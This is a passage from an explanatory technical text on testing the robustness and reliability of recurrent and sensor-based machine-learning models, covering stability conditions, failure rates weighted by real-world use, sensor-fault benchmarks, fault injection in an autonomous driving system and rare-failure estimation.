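To guarantee a label, the tester must also know how far the state is from a decision boundary. If the first unit's answer changes at zero and its unaltered state is 0.7, a shift of 0.5 cannot change the answer. *Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lim, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2021) defines an input's classification margin as the radius of the largest ball around it in which the label stays correct. The paper shows theoretically that stable dynamics can enlarge this margin, and that adding noise to the hidden state during training favours such dynamics.

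Engineers can check stability from the weights alone. Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, prove that a single-layer GRU whose state starts between −1 and 1 is stable in this sense if

R · (F/4 + r) < 1 − (Z/4) · (1 + m) / (1 − z)

R, F and Z are the norms of the weights from the old state to the new content, the reset gate and the update gate, respectively. r and z are upper limits on the two gates, and m is an upper limit on the size of the new content. The factor 1/4 is the steepest slope of the sigmoid.

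The condition becomes very strict if the network can hold its memory for a long time. If the update gate can reach 0.99, which keeps 99% of the old state, and m is close to 1, then Z must be below 0.02. The old state can then have almost no influence on when the gate opens or closes. Allowing it more influence requires lowering the gate's limit, which makes the network forget faster.

The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, and Bonassi and colleagues call the general version possibly very conservative. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) attributes this conservatism to worst-case bounds on norms. The condition requires its left side to be less than its right. For an ordinary GRU in an experiment with four simulated water tanks, the left side exceeded the right by more than 3,000, but this does not prove the network unstable.

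Bonassi and colleagues then trained a second GRU with a penalty for violating the condition. It met the condition in all three layers and predicted the water levels almost as well as the ordinary network, with a fit of 97.05% compared with 97.21%, where 100% is perfect. Training took 640 passes through the data instead of 383.

Whether the loss of accuracy is small depends on the task. Water tanks drain towards a level set by their pumps, so their starting levels gradually stop mattering, as the stable network's starting state does. Other tasks need a memory that does not fade. If a model's output must depend on whether someone pressed a switch yesterday, its state must stay different in the two cases even when all later readings are the same, and the stability property makes this impossible. The unit with a weight of 2 can store such a fact because it has two resting values, which is also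 why a brief disturbance can leave it permanently at the wrong one. Bonassi and colleagues warn that enforcing stability may also produce a poor model of a system that is itself unstable, such as an upright pendulum.

Stability guarantees that a network eventually recovers from false readings, but not that it recovers quickly. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (Yoshihara, Yamamoto et al., 2025) defines recovery time as the number of steps from the end of a disturbance until the output stays within a set tolerance of what it would have been without the disturbance. For the 0.9 unit, a difference in the state falls to 1% of its original size after 44 steps. With a weight of 0.5, this takes 7 steps, but the unit forgets true readings just as quickly.

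For LSTMs, Yoshihara and colleagues derive an upper limit on recovery time from the weights. Earlier stability conditions allowed for gate and state values that the network never produces. The new method repeatedly uses the limits on the states to tighten those on the gates, and vice versa. The stability guarantee requires a certain number to be below 1. On 20 LSTMs with random weights, 20 rounds of tightening lowered that number by 32% on average, enough for the guarantee to cover all 20 networks.

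Yoshihara and colleagues also added a training penalty that pushes this number further below 1. On a simulated system of two tanks, a stronger penalty shortened the recovery time but increased the prediction error. The extra rounds of tightening helped much less on these trained networks than on the random ones. The researchers expect that on tasks that depend more on long-term memory, the networks will lose more accuracy and the time limit will be looser.

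## From found failures to a failure rate

Attacks and certificates describe what can happen to a model within a perturbation budget. An engineer deciding whether to deploy the model also needs to know how often it will fail in use.

Reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under its operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs it meets in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, apply this idea to classifiers. They define the failure rate λ as the probability that the model misclassifies the next input:

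λ = Σ P(x) · fails(x)

The sum is over all possible inputs and becomes an integral for continuous readings. P(x) is the probability that x comes next, and fails(x) is 1 if the model misclassifies x and 0 otherwise. An attack searches for inputs with fails(x) = 1, regardless of P(x).

Suppose the activity classifier fails in two situations. In one, the phone restarts in the middle of a step. In the other, a slow walker's phone has slipped in its belt. An attack finds 1,000 failing inputs, almost all of them of the first kind:

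| | Restart during a step | Slow walker, slipped phone |
|---|---|---|
| Failing inputs from the attack | 990 | 10 |
| How often it occurs in use | 1 window in 1,000,000 | 1 window in 100 |
| Share of those windows the model gets wrong | 100% | 5% |
| Contribution to the failure rate | 0.000001 | 0.0005 |

Fixing the restart problem would remove 99% of the listed failures but only 0.2% of the failure rate. In a companion paper, *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021), the same group warns that attacks that ignore the operational profile may waste the testing budget in this way. They propose searching for "operational" adversarial examples, which are relatively likely to occur in use.

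Huang and colleagues separate debug testing, which looks for as many failures as possible so that engineers can fix them, from operational testing, which builds confidence that a system is reliable. They classify testRNN as debug testing but argue that the failures it finds are more realistic than those from gradient attacks because its inputs lie closer to real images. The average perturbation was 0.006 for testRNN and 0.013 to 0.014 for the attacks. But distance is only a rough guide to how probable an input is, as the earlier tilted-phone example showed.

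### What failure-free tests prove

Random testing can limit the failure rate even when no failure occurs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from a system that fails with probability p on each input. The probability that it handles n independent inputs without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 3,000 failure-free tests, a tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.001. If the true rate were 0.001 or higher, all 3,000 tests would pass at most 5% of the time. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the same claim would require about 4,700 tests.

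The rule holds only if the tester draws the inputs independently from the operational profile, knows the correct answer to each, and leaves the model unchanged. After retraining, the count starts again from zero.

Attacks violate the first of these conditions. If 300 of 1,000 attacks succeed, that doesn't mean the failure rate in use is 30%, because the altered inputs may almost never occur. Likewise, 3,000 unsuccessful attacks don't show that the rate is below 0.001. They may all have failed because of the same vanishing gradient, and none may have resembled data from a slow walker with a slipped phone.

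Overlapping windows violate the condition less obviously. If the window advances one reading at a time, just over a minute of accelerometer data yields 3,000 windows, all from one person with the phone in one position. Suppose the classifier fails on every window from one person in 50 and on nobody else. The failure rate is 2%, but a recording of one randomly chosen person has a 98% chance of containing no failures. The tester should count people instead of windows. If the classifier didn't fail on any of 60 randomly chosen people, the tester could say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than one person in 20.

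### Why very low rates are out of reach

The rule is practical for moderate requirements. To show that a fault detector fails less than once in 10,000 hours, a tester needs about 30,000 failure-free hours, or four months on ten similar machines. But aircraft controls and other life-critical systems have traditionally had to meet limits on failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours. Butler and Finelli of NASA calculate that a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission would run for about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

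They also examine two ways around this problem. One is to extrapolate from the failures that engineers have already fixed. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

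The other is to let several separately written programs vote, on the assumption that they rarely fail together. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Butler and Finelli add that experiments cannot confirm independence at very low failure rates, because joint failures would be too rare to observe. Separately trained networks can also fail together, as Zizzo and colleagues' two water-plant detectors did.

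The argument applies to learned systems because it treats the software as a black box. Zhao and colleagues likewise note that testing a highly reliable classifier requires a very large sample, since its errors are rare. Learned classifiers are also harder to test because someone usually has to label every test input, whereas engineers can check some conventional programs against a formal specification.

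Testing to the 10⁻⁹ target can be feasible for slow systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, could meet the target after 1.3 years of testing. They exclude such systems because real-time control requires many decisions a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ashmore also argues that following a standard without quantifying reliability may miss chances to reduce risk.

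### Faults that sensors develop

An operational profile for sensor data has to include faulty sensors, whose errors differ from adversarial perturbations in shape and size. A gradient attack makes a small change to each reading that depends on the model's weights. A fault usually affects one sensor, follows a simple pattern unrelated to the model, and can be many times larger than a typical attack budget. A stuck sensor also loses the signal entirely, whereas a small perturbation leaves most of it intact.

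The two overlap when the fault is small. A model that withstands every change of up to 0.1 per reading also withstands a constant bias of 0.1 and a drift that ends at 0.1.

*Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) tested models on ten kinds of fault. A virtual sensor uses readings from available sensors to estimate a quantity that is hard to measure. The paper's benchmark, MuViS-C, covers nine datasets. The models estimate two kinds of air pollution in Beijing, a wearer's heart rate, a concentration in the Tennessee Eastman chemical process, a battery's charge, a tyre's temperature and, in three datasets, the sideways speed of racing cars.

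Each test alters only one sensor channel. The severity s, measured in standard deviations of that channel, rises from 0.05 to 1 in 20 steps. The last column gives the average error over all models, datasets and severities, as a multiple of the error without a fault.

| Fault | Effect on the channel | Error multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Soft trimming | compresses values beyond a limit | 1.07 |
| Hard trimming | cuts values off at a limit | 1.13 |
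| Outliers | makes up to 30% of readings jump by up to 3 | 1.19 |
| Growing scale error | multiplies readings by a factor that rises to at most 3 | 1.29 |
| Curved drift | adds an error that grows with the square of time, up to 3 | 1.45 |
| Scale error | multiplies all readings by up to 3 | 1.46 |
| Noise | adds random errors with a standard deviation of up to 3 | 1.55 |
| Linear drift | adds an error that grows steadily, up to 3 | 1.55 |
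| Bias | adds a constant of up to 3 | 1.81 |
| Stuck value | replaces all readings with one value between 0 and 3 | 1.92 |

Brandt and colleagues compared six ordinary models and three robustness-trained versions of one of them, the transformer TST. PGD training uses adversarial perturbations, sensor dropout blanks out random channels, and F2F learns to reconstruct channels with simulated faults. In the next table, the first two columns compare each model with the best one on each dataset, so a model that was best everywhere would score 1. The last column again gives each model's error as a multiple of its own fault-free error.

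| Model | Error without faults | Error with faults | Error multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 1.45 | 1.20 | 1.28 |
| CatBoost (decision trees) | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.39 |
| xLSTM-Mixer (recurrent) | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.53 |
| ModernTCN (convolutional) | 1.03 | 1.40 | 2.11 |
| PatchTSMixer | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.40 |
| TST (transformer) | 1.33 | 1.48 | 1.72 |
| TST, PGD training | 1.76 | 1.43 | 1.25 |
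| TST, sensor dropout | 1.69 | 1.62 | 1.48 |
| TST, F2F | 1.60 | 1.32 | 1.27 |

The tree models did best under faults, and the recurrent model came close. ModernTCN was the most accurate without faults, but faults more than doubled its error. Rankings also varied by dataset. Under faults, ModernTCN had the lowest error of any model on heart rate, at 5.3 beats per minute, but the highest on tyre temperature.

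Every model did worse than a constant guess under at least one fault. On tyre temperature, five of the nine models did so at the lowest severity. This does not necessarily show extreme fragility, because the lowest severity is not always a mild fault. A stuck sensor, for example, loses its entire signal even at that setting.

When a separate system can detect the broken sensor, software can replace the sensor's readings with their average from training. The model trained with sensor dropout was prepared for this replacement. It then had the lowest error of all the models, only 3% higher than without a fault.

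Brandt and colleagues note that their ten faults are not exhaustive, that only one sensor fails at a time, that they tried the robust training on only one architecture, and that they did not vary the maximum size of 3. Their averages also weight every fault, channel and severity equally, so they are not failure rates. If 80% of a plant's faults were noise and 20% were bias, the benchmark's averages for each fault would give XGBoost an error multiple of about 1.31 and F2F about 1.50. If the shares were reversed, F2F would have the lower multiple, 1.40 against XGBoost's 1.49.

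### Whether resistance to attacks carries over

PGD training lowered the transformer's error multiple from 1.72 to 1.25, the best value in the comparison. The training perturbations were at most 0.3, while the faults reached 3, so training against small worst-case changes seems to have helped with much larger natural ones.

Accuracy improved much less than relative robustness. PGD training raised the error without faults by a third, so the error with faults fell by only 3%. On heart rate, the ordinary transformer was off by 12.5 beats per minute with faults, while the PGD-trained one was off by 13.1 without any. On tyre temperature, however, PGD training nearly halved the error with faults and slightly lowered the error without them, though that dataset has only 280 test windows.

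Brandt and colleagues also chose the PGD settings by testing candidates on bias, noise and a stuck sensor. This was a sensible way to tune for robustness, but part of the improvement may come from selecting for resistance to faults rather than from the adversarial training itself. They did not report how well any model withstood attacks. To learn whether attack results predict robustness to faults, a tester would have to rank all nine models by how well they withstand attacks and compare that with their ranking under faults.

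### Searching for harmful faults in a driving system

A worst-case search can also use sensor faults instead of free perturbations. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) does this for Baidu Apollo, an industrial driving system. Apollo combines cameras with lidar, which measures distances by laser, so in principle one sensor can compensate for the other's errors. The paper's tool, FADE, models 16 kinds of camera fault alone. Seven come from damage or displacement, such as a cracked lens, and nine from the surroundings, such as raindrops on the lens.

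A genetic algorithm varies the details of each fault, such as the angle and transparency of the raindrops. FADE then runs the same traffic scene with and without the fault. If the car breaks a safety rule only in the faulty run, the fault is the likely cause. This comparison excludes scenes in which the car would have failed anyway, which earlier fault-injection studies did not do.

Tian and colleagues reproduced more than 60% of the violations on a real Apollo vehicle. This is much better evidence of physical realism than an attack on stored data provides. But it does not establish a failure rate, because the algorithm chose faults for the harm they caused rather than for how often they occur on the road.

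### The case for attacks

Defenders of attack-based testing can reply that a failure rate is little help to an engineer repairing the model, and that random tests find failures slowly. In the slow-walker example, 1,000 random windows would include about ten of slow walkers with a slipped phone. The model gets only 5% of those wrong, so the tester would have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one such failure.

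*Adversarial Weakness Recognition for Efficient Black-Box Validation*, a student project by Moss at Stanford, measured how much a guided search can help without altering any input. It tested a small network that misread about 7% of handwritten digits. A second network learned from earlier failures to pick digits that the first would probably misread. About 24% of its picks were failures, compared with 6% of random picks. However, when checked on all 10,000 digits, the second network missed 77% of the failures. Its picks give an engineer more failures to study per test, but many failures could remain even if the first network read every pick correctly.

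The other reply is that an intelligent adversary does not follow the operational profile. Suppose someone can make the phone restart during a step and does so in one window in a thousand. That failure's contribution rises from 0.000001 to 0.001, twice that of the slow walkers. This problem is constant in fraud detection, because criminals repeat whatever works. A patient's wristband may have no such adversary, although a wearer whose insurer rewards exercise would have a reason to fake walking. When someone has a motive to cause failures, past use poorly predicts future inputs, so the tester has to consider the worst case as well as the average.

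### Weighting failures by use

Zhao and colleagues combine the two kinds of evidence. They divide the input space into small cells, estimate how often the model fails in each, and weight the results by how often use reaches that cell:

λ = Σ P(cell) · failure rate within the cell

Each cell must be small enough that all inputs in it share the same correct label. Zhao and colleagues therefore measure the smallest distance between two examples with different labels and make the cells slightly smaller than that. They estimate P(cell) by placing a smooth bump of probability around each known example and adding up the bumps. They test random inputs within each cell.

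| Data | Ordinary test error | Average over cells | Weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| Small photographs | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

On the digits, weighting cut the estimate by almost two thirds, so the model failed mostly in cells where data are rare. On the points, weighting raised the estimate because errors clustered near the boundary between the classes, where the data were dense.

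These figures depend on strong assumptions. Zhao and colleagues treat the dataset as a random sample of use, but developers often collect equal numbers of examples for each class. An activity dataset with as much stair climbing as lying down would badly misrepresent a patient's day. When a cell contains no labelled example, Zhao and colleagues take the model's majority answer as correct, which hides any cell where the model is consistently wrong. The number of cells also grows very quickly with the number of readings, so for the images they compressed each input to 8 or 16 numbers and tested only the most heavily used cells.

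The published confidence limit also needs checking. For the points, the paper reports an estimate of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper limit of 0.004899. Its formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate, which would give about 0.0088. The published limit fits only if the column labelled as variance contains the standard deviation.

### Estimating rare failures

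Random tests within a cell become inefficient when failures there are rare. For the images, Zhao and colleagues used multilevel splitting, a method that Webb and colleagues had adapted to neural networks. It breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones:

P(failure) = P(level 1) · P(level 2 | level 1) · … · P(failure | last level)

Each level sets a smaller maximum gap between the scores of the correct class and the nearest wrong class. The tester draws 1,000 random inputs from the cell and keeps the 100 with the smallest gaps, the largest of which becomes the first level. The tester then makes slightly altered copies of the 100, accepting only copies that stay within the level, until there are 1,000 inputs again. If each of six rounds keeps a tenth of the inputs and the last 100 all fail, the failure probability is about 0.1⁶, or one in a million. This takes several thousand runs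 of the model, whereas the same number of random tests would probably find no failure.

Like an attack, the method moves towards failure, but it also records the share of inputs that gets through each round and uses these shares to calculate a probability of failure. It can miss failures, as an attack can, when the model fails abruptly in a small area and the gap doesn't narrow nearby. The early rounds may then discard every input that would have led there.

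On the digits, the method took 0.43 seconds per cell, or about 20 hours for all 170,000 cells run sequentially. On the photographs, it took 6.74 seconds per cell. Zhao and colleagues gave no confidence limits for either dataset because the method they adopted did not give the variance within each cell.

A tester cannot get a failure rate by reweighting the inputs an ordinary attack finds, because that requires knowing how likely the attack was to select each one. But the attack can show where to sample. Suppose it finds failures among slow walkers whose phone has slipped. The tester records 500 independent windows of this kind and the model gets 25 wrong, so with 95% confidence it fails on less than about 7% of them. If such windows make up 1% of use, they contribute at most 0.0007 to the overall failure rate. The tester then draws 3,000 independent windows from the rest of use and finds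 no failures, so with 95% confidence the rest contributes at most 0.001. The overall failure rate is therefore below about 0.0017 with at least 90% confidence, since each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. More than half of that bound comes from the rest of use, where neither the attack nor the random tests found a failure.
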